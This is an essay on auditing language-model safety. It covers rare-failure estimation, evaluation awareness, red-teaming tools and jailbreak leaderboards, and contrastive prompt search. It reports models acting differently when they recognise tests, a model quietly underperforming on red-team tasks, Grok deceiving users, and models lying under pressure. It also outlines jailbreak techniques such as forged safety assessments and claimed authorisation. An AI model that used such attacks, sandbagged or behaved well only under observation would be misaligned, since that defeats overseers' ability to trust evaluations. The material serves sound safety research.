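To make the copy, the researchers use the refusal direction to push the model's activations away from refusal. A strong push produces many harmful answers, but they are kinds the original would almost never give, so the estimate then depends heavily on a few samples with large weights. The researchers keep the copy close to the original by blending the two models' probabilities at each token and by having the copy write only the first few tokens before the original finishes the answer. They choose the strength of the push, the blend and the switching point together, using a tenth of the requests.

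The method's estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate failure rates around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, and there it saved the most samples when the failure was rarest.

The method assumes that the copy can produce every kind of harmful answer the original produces, and often enough to turn up in the sample. If the original sometimes fails in a way that the copy almost never does, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error. The method also requires white-box access and an accurate judge. The researchers could check it only against 10,000 plain samples, and they left out requests for which those samples contained no failure. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, far below the rates this check covers.

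A developer cannot predict from an estimate for one request what will happen across a million different ones. In 2025, Jones, Tong and colleagues used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with how the largest value in a sample grows as the sample does, to estimate the highest probability of a harmful answer among many requests from a smaller sample. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. As Angell and colleagues describe it, the method requires a known distribution of inputs after release, so it assumes that test requests resemble future ones. It also uses the probability of one fixed, hand-written harmful output in place of the probability of any harmful output, because finding the true probability by sampling took too much compute. A model may be very unlikely to produce that exact text and still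 produce other harmful answers.

Angell and colleagues replace the fixed output with their own estimates. If F(τ) is the share of test requests whose failure rate is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n future requests exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

They tested this on the 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% to predict the worst cases among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. But the test was easy, because a random split puts rewordings of the same question on both sides. A disabling context that users invent next year may resemble nothing in the auditor's set.

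In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) searched for rare failures instead of estimating their rate. Plain sampling uses most of its computation on near-identical refusals. Their method generates the beginnings of many answers, drops those that duplicate others or seem unlikely to lead to a failure, and extends the rest. It found failures about as often as large-scale plain sampling did, with 8% to 29% of the computation.

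This method works if safety training has made harmful answers unlikely without removing the ability to give them, and if those answers differ in meaning from refusals. Plots of Llama-2-13B-Chat's answers to three harmful requests mostly support the second assumption, though the two kinds of answer overlap somewhat. The assumption seems less safe when the behaviour being tested is caution, because an agent that asks before deleting files may write nearly the same report as one that deletes them without asking. Because the method deliberately favours unusual answers, an auditor who finds a failure learns that it is possible but still has to measure how often it happens with and without the context.

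The estimates of Angell and colleagues may be more useful for guiding a search over contexts than as a final measurement. When failures are rare, plain sampling gives zero for nearly every context, so the auditor cannot tell which contexts come closest to working. With estimated probabilities, the auditor can distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance of failure from a one-in-a-thousand chance and develop the more promising context further.

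### The test as part of the context

All these estimates hold only for the kind of input that the auditor samples, and every such input comes from a test. An oddly convenient tool or an obvious temptation can reveal to the model that it is being tested. If the model then behaves better, the context that disables the safety behaviour is the absence of such signs, and drawing more samples from the same test will not produce that context.

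Comparing runs with and without a suspect context only partly corrects for a model behaving more safely when it recognises a test, because both sets of runs are tests. If the model recognises this and almost never fails in either set, the comparison won't show the context's effect. A contrived document might also weaken refusals while making the test easier to recognise, so that the two effects cancel out.

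The AISI team examined how well models can tell tests from real use. They started from Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model tests another by playing the user and simulating the software tools. They rebuilt Petri to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, after studying the requests that Claude Code sends. To compare the same kind of work in real and simulated settings, they summarised the tasks from real Claude Code sessions at their institute and ran those tasks through the simulation.

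When Souly and colleagues showed models one simulated session and one real one, most did worse than chance at identifying the simulation, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But the models could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real sessions, often by pointing to the high stakes. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes awareness of being tested that comes from the environment from awareness that comes from the task. The new simulation mostly removed the first kind but not the second, which may be unavoidable. Awareness that comes from the task harms the results less if the same task would also make the model suspicious in real use.

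Models sometimes suggested, without being prompted, that they might be in a test. Across the test scenarios, the early Opus 4.5 did this in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers could not read its reasoning. The figures also depend on which versions of a conversation are counted, because the model running the test can rewind and try again, and often does so after the model being tested mentions a test. Counting only the final version would miss many of these mentions, so the team also reported how often they occurred in any version and on average across versions.

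Souly and colleagues found no evidence that any of the four models sabotaged the research, but they caution that a model might do so only when confident that nobody would catch it, or in response to a trigger they did not try. They came across one apparent disabling context by accident in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help edit transcripts to make models under test report being in real use, then complied after a researcher added a file of questions and answers explaining why the work mattered. The early Opus 4.5 still refused with the same file present. This is a single anecdote with no repeated samples.

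To learn whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to alter that recognition and observe what the model does, because a model can mention a test without acting differently. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed internal features related to tests. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Some of its good behaviour had apparently depended on recognising the test, although suppressing features can disturb a model in other ways too. The talk also reports that some alignment training at least doubled test awareness in OpenAI's o3 model. Higher test scores after such training may therefore come partly from better recognition of tests.

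Auditors can also change whether a model recognises a test by telling it that it is being tested. peralice took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

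OpenAI's results make it harder to assume that models behave better when they recognise a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured substantially improved the results if the description was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong. The gap between test and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

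This may explain why peralice's line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2. The line announced a test and, by mentioning agent behaviour, came close to naming the objective. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind found something similar in Gemini, which acted unethically more often when it took an artificial scenario for a puzzle or a hacking exercise. A test can therefore produce failures that would not occur in ordinary use, as well as hide some that would. An auditor who finds a disabling context in an obviously artificial setting should check whether the model took it for a game.

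How often a model notices a test is a poor guide to how far the test's results can be trusted. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reading of the model's internal activations connected awareness of a test to a choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the model's system card gives little idea of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Counts based on what models write are even harder to interpret. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found stated awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may write about them less.

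OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) treats fixed tests as one of several methods, alongside monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. Another method replays real conversations with a new model before its release, which avoids invented scenarios. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, test awareness was much closer to its real-traffic level in these replays than in traditional tests. The weak point was tools, because their responses have to be simulated convincingly.

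Replays cover only what users already do. OpenAI describes the method as representative of risks above a certain prevalence in current traffic. A disabling context that comes up once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of 100,000. To test it, the auditor would have to write it, and the model could recognise from the writing that it was being tested.

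## Red-teaming with human and automated attackers

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. With language models, the search runs in a loop. A proposer writes a context, the model under test (the target) answers, a judge scores the answer, and the proposer uses the score to decide what to write next. The proposer can be a person, another language model or a program that combines known tricks.

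The proposer searches for a context c that maximises the average score E[s(y)], where y is the target's answer to request x in context c, and s(y) is the judge's score for that answer. The choice of s strongly affects what the search finds. If the judge gives 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for anything else, and the first hundred attempts fail, the scores don't show which attempt came closest. A graded score, or the wording of the refusals, gives the proposer information it can use to improve its next attempt. But a proposer that learns from the score can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, for instance by getting the target to write answers that sound technical but contain nothing usable.

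Auditors can make the judge strict so that it counts fewer failed attacks as successes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, counted an attack as successful only if the answer complied with the request, stayed on its subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. Compared with human labels for 600 answers, this judge wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. That trade-off is sensible for a search because most hits are real, but the counts are probably too low.

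### Human experts

A human expert reads a refusal, guesses what prompted it and tries something else. The main drawback is the time this takes. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the UK AI Security Institute could still jailbreak every leading model, but getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

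The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people attack anonymous models for prizes. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records 8.5 million conversations since September 2024 and more than $1 million in prizes. The relaunched contest offers another $300,000 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

Most participants never break a model. Gray Swan lists 4,508 red-teamers, of whom only 1,179 succeeded. The group sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of those broke a model. The successful red-teamers averaged 133 breaks each, presumably often by reusing a trick that had already worked, so the 157,308 breaks may represent far fewer distinct weaknesses.

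### Attacker models

In 2023, Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which uses a language model instead of a human expert to write attacks. The attacker model receives a harmful goal and writes a prompt. It then receives the target's answer and the judge's score, analyses why the attempt failed and rewrites the prompt. PAIR needs only black-box access, and it often succeeded against the models of the time in fewer than twenty queries. Its prompts are readable text, whereas searches that use gradients to choose tokens often produce gibberish.

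PAIR relies on persuasion techniques that a general-purpose model has already learned. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li and colleagues (2025) instead trained models for the task. They first trained an investigator model to take an answer and write a prompt that might have produced it. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the investigator for prompts that were more likely to produce the chosen behaviour. The investigators succeeded on 100% of a standard set of harmful behaviours and made the target model state falsehoods 85% of the time. Training takes far more compute than a PAIR run, but a trained investigator can write prompts for new goals without starting the search again.

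The results of an automated search depend on how much effort the attacking model makes. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI found its GPT-6 Astra model quietly underperformed on safety research tasks, including red-teaming, and that its monitors mostly missed this. If such a model finds no disabling context, the target may be robust or the attacker may have held back. An auditor can check this by first testing the attacker on a model with a known weakness.

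### Agents that build whole scenarios

PAIR starts from a request that the target should refuse. Many failures of honesty or caution involve no such request and appear only after several turns of conversation or several tool calls. Petri, which the UK institute adapted for its sabotage tests, searches for these failures.

A Petri audit starts from a seed, a short instruction describing what to test. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the auditor model turns the seed into a full scenario, including the target's system prompt, and converses with the target for up to 30 turns. If the target resists, the auditor rewinds the conversation and tries another approach. Afterwards, a judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily).

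The judge's score comes too late to guide the conversation. During the audit, the auditor relies on its own reading of the target's replies, and the scores mostly help people decide which seeds to write or revise. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* names a weak auditor as the most common cause of disappointing results. It recommends checking whether the audit failed or got stuck in a loop before interpreting the target's scores, because a bad audit can make the target look well behaved. A full run takes a few hours, and the auditor usually accounts for most of the tokens.

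Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) gives results from 181 seeds, each run with two auditors and scored by three judges. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 deceived users unusually often, typically by doing something nobody had asked for and then misdescribing it when questioned.

The same release tried to make the scenarios more realistic. One model checked the auditor's moves and sent back implausible ones, and the researchers rewrote seeds that gave the test away. These changes cut the rate at which Claude models recognised a test by a median of 47.3%. They also lowered some models' scores for taking drastic action unprompted, apparently because those models missed opportunities to misbehave that now came later and among more mundane material. An auditor who looked only at the scores might have mistaken the drop for greater caution.

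Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit. Dish, an add-on for Petri's third version, runs the target with the system prompt and surrounding software it has in actual use. The third version also works with Bloom, which examines one chosen behaviour in depth.

Researchers can measure how much auditing agents miss by testing them on models deliberately given known behaviours. In 2025, Anthropic built test models with unusual behaviours, and its red-teaming agent found seven of the ten. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The three models had not been trained to hide what they did, so they were easier to catch than a model that behaves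 well whenever it suspects a test.

### Why searches collapse onto a few strategies

Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches* reports that Anthropic's investigator agent settled on two broad strategies when it audited Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The agent either wrote the beginning of the target's answer or presented a harmful request as research, professional training or fiction. It did not find subtler problems that Anthropic had already documented, such as blackmail.

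Collapse of this kind follows from the objective. Let q(c) be the probability that the proposer uses strategy c, and r(c) the strategy's success rate. The average score is

Σ q(c) · r(c),

which is highest when the proposer always uses the most successful strategy. Suppose fiction works 60% of the time, false authority 55% and encoded text 50%. A proposer that uses only fiction scores 0.60, while one that divides its attempts equally scores 0.55. The search therefore discourages variety, although the auditor would much rather know about all three weaknesses.

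A diversity term changes the objective so that novelty also counts. A simple version scores each strategy as

r(c) − λ · ln q₀(c),

where q₀(c) is how often earlier rounds used the strategy and λ sets the weight on novelty. If earlier rounds used fiction 90% of the time and the other two 5% each, then with λ = 0.1 fiction scores 0.61, false authority 0.85 and encoded text 0.80. The next round moves to false authority. Li and colleagues use a more elaborate objective, based on an optimisation method called the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which encourages each round of training to find prompts that earlier rounds missed. Their investigators ended up with a variety of strategies that people could recognise.

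Novelty is easy to overvalue. In the example, a useless strategy that earlier rounds used once in a million attempts would score 1.38, well above any strategy that works. The way difference is measured also matters. A measure based on wording may score a hundred rewordings of one persona as varied, even though they all exploit the same weakness.

A cruder solution is to set quotas. Timm and colleagues divided their attacks roughly equally among 23 core strategies, even in a set that an experienced red-teamer assembled by hand. The expert could choose what to combine with each strategy but could not use a favourite strategy for every attack. Petri's library of seeds has a similar effect, because each seed gives the auditor something different to investigate.

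### Where models stand

A model can refuse every direct harmful request and still be very easy to break. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found this when they tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in May 2026. The model refused all their direct requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but each of the three attacks they then tried succeeded almost every time.

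The quickest attack took about 15 minutes and worked on 100% of requests. It was an unmodified jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. An attack that claimed special authorisation took 45 minutes to develop, and one that began the model's answer with a forged safety assessment took 150 minutes. Both succeeded 99.6% of the time.

Testing with old attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. The cloud company Ubicloud scored the same model at 93.5 out of 100 on a jailbreak benchmark of attacks generated by PAIR and a gradient-based method, and three other recent models at 99.5 or higher. If the benchmark used stored prompts, as seems likely, nobody had adapted them to these models, so a high score shows little beyond resistance to those particular prompts.

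FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, covers more models and far more attacks. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for attacks, including personas, forged conversations, encodings and fixed follow-up questions. Most came from public sources, and the full set can form more than 100 million combinations. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that the red-teamer designed, using requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

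To save money, they screened each combination on eight requests per area, retested the promising ones on 24 new requests, and ran the remaining ones on all 72. A combination counted as a *universal jailbreak* if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
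|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would actually cost. Expertise made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. However, the two sets gave similar rankings of which models and areas were weakest (a rank correlation of 0.93). Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on known weak points more effective without uncovering new kinds of weakness. It had little chance of uncovering any, since both sets used the same building blocks.

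*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes its result as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Finding no successes in 1,000 random tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, which would be 300,000 of the 100 million combinations. The leaderboard's attacks are also fixed in advance and do not change in response to the target's answers. Timm and colleagues expected adaptive attacks to do better against the strongest models but could not afford to run them on this scale.

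Gray Swan has since tested some later models with its own jailbreaks. In November 2026, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. These rates are not comparable with FAR.AI's counts, because an attack can work once without working on most requests. They are also less reassuring than they look, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance per attempt would give a 76% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be quite different.

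A model that refused everything would come top on all of these figures, because none of them penalises refusing too much. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that also measures whether models answer harmless requests, alongside a test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

### What a successful attack leaves open

A successful attack shows that some context is enough to remove a safety behaviour, but not which part of the context was responsible. In the attack that broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a forged safety assessment, for example, the attacker controlled the system prompt, the request and the start of the answer. The attack succeeded 99.6% of the time, but we can't tell from this whether the assessment would have worked alone, or whether a much plainer opening would have worked just as well.

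FAR.AI's data suggest that the attacks auditors find often contain useless parts. Several building blocks in the random combinations made no difference to success or slightly reduced it. A combination containing one of these could still succeed because of its other parts, and someone who studied only that prompt might attribute its success to the wrong part.

The natural reply is that an auditor with thousands of attacks can look for what the successful ones share. Timm and colleagues did this by calculating each building block's *lift*,

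P(success | block present) − P(success | block absent).

The five blocks the expert favoured most all had positive lift. Some blocks helped against both weaker models in every area, while others helped only in some cases.

This is a good reply, but it depends on how the attacks were collected. A list of successful attacks is not enough, because finding a persona in 80% of them doesn't show that personas help if 80% of the failed attacks use one too. The expert's set is also a poor basis for the calculation, because effective blocks tend to appear in it together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Timm and colleagues used the random combinations, where each block was present or absent independently of the others.

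Even then, lift is an average and can hide how blocks work together. Suppose two blocks do nothing separately but succeed 40% of the time together, and each appears in half of all attacks. Each will have a lift of 20 percentage points. To find out what mattered in a particular prompt, an auditor has to change its parts and run it again.

Mining attacks doesn't reveal how common disabling contexts are in ordinary use either. Let π(c) be the share of real conversations that contain context c. The overall failure rate for a request x is then

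Σ π(c) · P(failure | c, x).

Red-teaming can estimate the second factor for the contexts it finds, but not π(c), since the proposer chose those contexts because they worked. Petri has the same problem. Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are meaningful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on the largely arbitrary number of seeds that could bring out each behaviour.

Realistic attacks can narrow the gap. According to a profile in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the nonprofit lab Transluce trains attacker models to write natural prompts and calculates a lower bound on how often and how strongly a target model shows some behaviour. A developer with access to usage records could also search them for the elements that mining found. If a claim of special authorisation appeared in one conversation in 100,000 and led to a failure in half of those, it would cause five failures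 per million conversations. Any contexts that the search had missed could only add to that number.

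## Contrastive input search on single prompts

To learn which part of a context matters, an auditor can keep the request fixed, change one element of the context and compare how often the model refuses. A *contrastive pair* is two inputs that make the same request but differ in one controlled respect. The *flip rate* is the share of trials in which the change turns refusal into compliance, or the reverse. For example, *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Python process (a running program) but answered when "terminate" replaced "kill".

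The method needs only black-box access. An element can be a word, a sentence or a whole document, as long as the auditor can remove it without disturbing the rest.

### Deletion and addition

Suppose a model refuses a request on its own but complies when the context contains eight elements: a job title, an employer, a stated purpose, a research abstract, a persona, a formatting rule, an earlier exchange and a description of a tool. Each element can be present or absent, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Testing each combination 50 times would take 12,800 answers for a single request.

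Deletion removes one element at a time from the full context, and addition adds one element at a time to the bare request. Including the unmodified full context and bare request, the two methods require 18 conditions, or 900 answers.

Suppose the job title and the purpose prevent the refusal only when they appear together. Deletion finds both, because removing either one brings the refusal back. Addition finds neither, because adding just one to the bare request changes nothing. If either one is enough alone, addition finds both, but deletion finds neither because the remaining one still prevents the refusal.

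An auditor should try both deletion and addition before calling an element harmless. If only deletion finds an element, it needs another element to switch off the refusal, but removing it is enough to restore the refusal. If only addition finds it, something else in the context can take its place, so a developer who removes that element alone won't restore the refusal. An element that both methods find works alone and has no substitute in the context.

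Even both methods together can miss the elements that matter. Suppose the title and purpose together are enough to switch off the safety behaviour, and so are the persona and abstract. Removing any one element leaves at least one pair intact, and adding any one element alone is not enough, so all eight elements appear to have no effect even though the full context switches off the behaviour every time.

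| How the elements work | Deletion finds | Addition finds | Repeated halving finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two elements work only together | Both | Neither | Both |
| Either of two elements is enough | Neither | Both | One of them |
| Either of two pairs is enough | None | None | One pair |

### Repeated halving

Repeated halving removes large blocks of the context before small ones. It comes from software testing, where the general technique is called delta debugging. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) recounts that Zeller and Hildebrandt introduced an algorithm for reducing a failing input to a minimal cause.

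The auditor splits the context into two blocks and tests what remains when each is removed. If the model still doesn't refuse, the remaining text becomes the new context. If the model refuses in both cases, the auditor splits the context into smaller blocks and tries again. The search stops when removing any single remaining element would bring the refusal back.

Suppose elements 2 and 7 of the eight work only together. Removing either half separates them, so the auditor moves to blocks of two, discards 3 and 4, then 5 and 6, and finally 1 and 8. This takes 14 tests with the version of the algorithm that Zhou and colleagues use, compared with eight for simple deletion. Halving saves tests when the context is long. If one sentence in a thousand is responsible, halving finds it in about 20 tests at most, while deletion can take up to 1,000.

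Halving also handles substitutes better than deletion does, because its removals are permanent. If element 2 or element 7 alone would be enough to switch off the safety behaviour, the search discards one and ends with the other, without showing that the discarded one would also work. To look for more causes, the auditor can remove the one found from the original context and search again, repeating this until the remaining context no longer switches off the behaviour.

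Zhou and colleagues applied the method in the opposite direction, looking for the smallest part of a refused prompt that a model would still refuse. The search took about 11 calls to the model on a test set whose prompts averaged 8 words, and about 18 calls on one whose prompts averaged 18 words. That is roughly one call per word, so halving saved few calls on prompts this short.

Rewriting only the fragment that the search had found ended the refusal for 86% of the shorter prompts but only 52% of the longer ones, averaged over six models. Rewriting the whole prompt ended it for 64% of the longer ones. Some of the longer prompts probably contained a second trigger that was enough to cause a refusal, and a search that returns only one cause would miss it.

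*SkillReducer* (2026), which uses delta debugging to shorten instructions for agents, also states the assumption that the test is monotone, meaning that a set of elements that works must still work when more elements are added. Prompts can violate this assumption. For example, a safety reminder might cancel the effect of a persona, so that the context works only without the reminder. A shortened prompt may also work for a different reason from the original.

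Randomness is another difficulty, because each step of the search depends on the one before. If an auditor judges each test correctly 95% of the time, the chance of getting 14 in a row right is only 49%. Zhou and colleagues reduced the randomness by setting the models to always choose the most likely token. An auditor who wants to measure how often a behaviour occurs can't do that and has to sample enough responses at each step instead.

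### Factorial designs

A factorial design varies several elements at once and tests their combinations. Every answer then provides information about every element. In the full design with eight elements, the job title is present in 128 combinations and absent in the other 128, so the auditor can compare the averages of the two halves.

Like the lift of an attack's building blocks, these averages can hide how elements work together. If the title and purpose work only together, adding the title raises compliance from 0% to 100% in the half of the combinations that include the purpose. If either is enough, adding the title has the same effect in the half that *lack* the purpose. The average effect is 50 percentage points both times. What separates the two cases is the interaction between the elements,

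I = P(both) − P(title only) − P(purpose only) + P(neither),

where P is the rate of compliance. When the elements work only together, I = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. When either is enough, I = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

The auditor rarely needs to test all 256 combinations. A well-chosen set of 64 is enough to estimate all eight average effects and all 28 pairwise interactions, if interactions among three or more elements are negligible. That assumption would be risky if a jailbreak depended on three elements together. In practice, an auditor might use deletion and addition to narrow eight elements down to three or four, then test every combination of those.

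### Political words and insecure code

The security company CrowdStrike used a partly factorial design to test whether politically sensitive words made the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code. Avoiding security holes is a form of caution, and a user who doesn't read the code closely may not notice when the model fails to do this.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks and a one-sentence system prompt telling the model it was a code-generating assistant. The researchers added a type of client, such as a financial institution, and a political or geographical detail, such as "based in Taiwan", to this sentence. Twelve client settings and nine political settings, each set including "none", gave 108 combinations, and 13 named organisations brought the total to 121 configurations. Running each task five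 times gave 250 answers per configuration. A second model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). In 91% of 85 checked answers, it agreed with a human about whether the code was vulnerable.

CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added context, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%. The code was also significantly less secure when prompts mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

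The headline comparison changes two things, however, because the baseline mentions neither Tibet nor an industrial control system. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports 22.8% for an industrial control system alone. If that figure comes from the same runs, mentioning the industrial control system accounts for nearly half of the increase, and mentioning Tibet adds 4.4 percentage points. If Tibet had no effect, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about a quarter of the time with 250 independent answers in each condition. Tibet may still have an effect. The full grid combines it with all twelve client settings, for a total of 3,000 answers, but CrowdStrike does not publish the average over them.

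The effect was much larger when the client was the Islamic State, for which Tom's Hardware gives a rate of 42.1%. That is hard to attribute to chance, but it also weakens the political explanation, since a developer in any country might train a model to be wary of terrorists. CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek's training may have led the model to associate certain names with bad things in general, and that this association affected its code, but says it has too little information to know. Press reports have also suggested that the training data may have contained less material relevant to some regions.

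Refusals also complicate the comparison. DeepSeek-R1 declined 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong and 61% of those for the Islamic State. The tasks it completed may be unrepresentative, and the rate of flaws in their code could differ for that reason alone.

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz reports failing to reproduce the result. Testing two of the triggers and a control on 20 tasks, with five answers each, showed no noticeable difference. There was still no difference when the judging used yes-or-no questions about specific flaws, or when the test used 282 prompts from an existing security test and a program instead of a language model to check the code.

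The first attempt was a weak test because, with 100 answers per condition, a true increase from 19% to 27.2% would reach statistical significance only about 28% of the time. The baseline was also much higher, with 85% of the code rated vulnerable before any trigger was added, so the rate could not rise much further. A commenter who read the answers agreed that the code was that insecure. gersonkroiz also points out that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design. The trigger effect therefore remains unsettled, especially for Tibet, and some positive results may be false alarms because of the number of configurations tested.

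### Grok's system prompt

In July 2025, the chatbot Grok began writing extremist posts on the social network X. Its developer, xAI, blamed an update that had added outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

xAI searched for the cause by deletion. Its statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, mentions "multiple ablations and experiments", an ablation being the removal of a part to see what changes. It identifies three lines. One told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to match the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce users' existing leanings,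 including hate speech earlier in a thread. It singled out the instruction to match the tone.

In its statement, xAI did not give rates or say whether it removed the lines one at a time. If removing any one of the three stopped the posts, the lines worked only together. If each was enough alone, removing just one would have changed nothing, and xAI must have found them some other way. xAI deleted all the added instructions, so the fix did not depend on how the lines interacted.

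PolitiFact reports that xAI had also updated Grok's public system prompt over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Fortune (2025) quotes a further line that told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. The three instructions that xAI identified may have had their effect only in combination with these lines. To find out, xAI would have had to test four conditions: the old and new public prompts, each with and without those three instructions. It did not mention such a test in its statement.

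Outsiders could only compare Grok before and after its prompt changed. The New York Times asked it the same questions under different versions of the prompt and found that by 11 July its answers to more than half of them had moved to the right, according to The Decoder. Keeping the questions fixed was a good control, but Elon Musk had also announced on 4 July that Grok had improved significantly. If the model itself changed that week, this comparison can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the instructions.

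### Pressure and honesty

The MASK benchmark applies the same logic to honesty, using neutral questions as the control for prompts that pressure the model. Ren and colleagues built it from 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact.

Several of Ren and colleagues' design rules work as controls. A pressure prompt may give the model a reason to say something false, but it must not offer new evidence, because the model might then honestly change its answer. They also exclude matters of opinion and obvious fiction, where a false statement need not be a lie. They avoid placeholder names such as "ABC Company", which could suggest to the model that nobody will be deceived. For yes-or-no facts, they ask two further indirect questions to check that the model's neutral answer is stable.

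To check the results, they asked GPT-4o in a follow-up, with the pressure removed, whether its previous answer had been true. The model's replies agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. In a separate sample of 150 examples, human labels matched the automated ones for 86.4%.

When the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted an example if any run contained a lie, the share of examples with a lie rose from 26.6% to 42.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 44.5% to 63.0% for GPT-4o.

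MASK is a less controlled comparison than the CrowdStrike grid because it keeps the fact fixed but changes the request. Writing a press statement and answering a factual question are different tasks, usually with different system prompts. The benchmark can therefore show that a model contradicts itself, but not whether the incentive, the role or the writing task caused the contradiction. An auditor could separate these by asking for the same press statement with any reason to mislead removed. Ren and colleagues also selected or reworked the examples to draw out deceptive answers, so the rates are a poor measure of how often ordinary pressure leads to lies.

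One cleaner test added an instruction to be honest to the system prompt and left the rest of the pressure prompt unchanged. The honesty score rose by 12.2% for Llama-2-7B and 8.8% for Llama-2-13B, two small models from Meta, but both still told many lies under pressure.

### Matched controls

Removing a sentence also shortens the prompt, may change its topic and can leave it ungrammatical. Any of these could change the model's behaviour. Some of the fragments Zhou and colleagues found, such as "some questionable methods taxes?", are so garbled that a model might react to them differently than it would to the original sentence.

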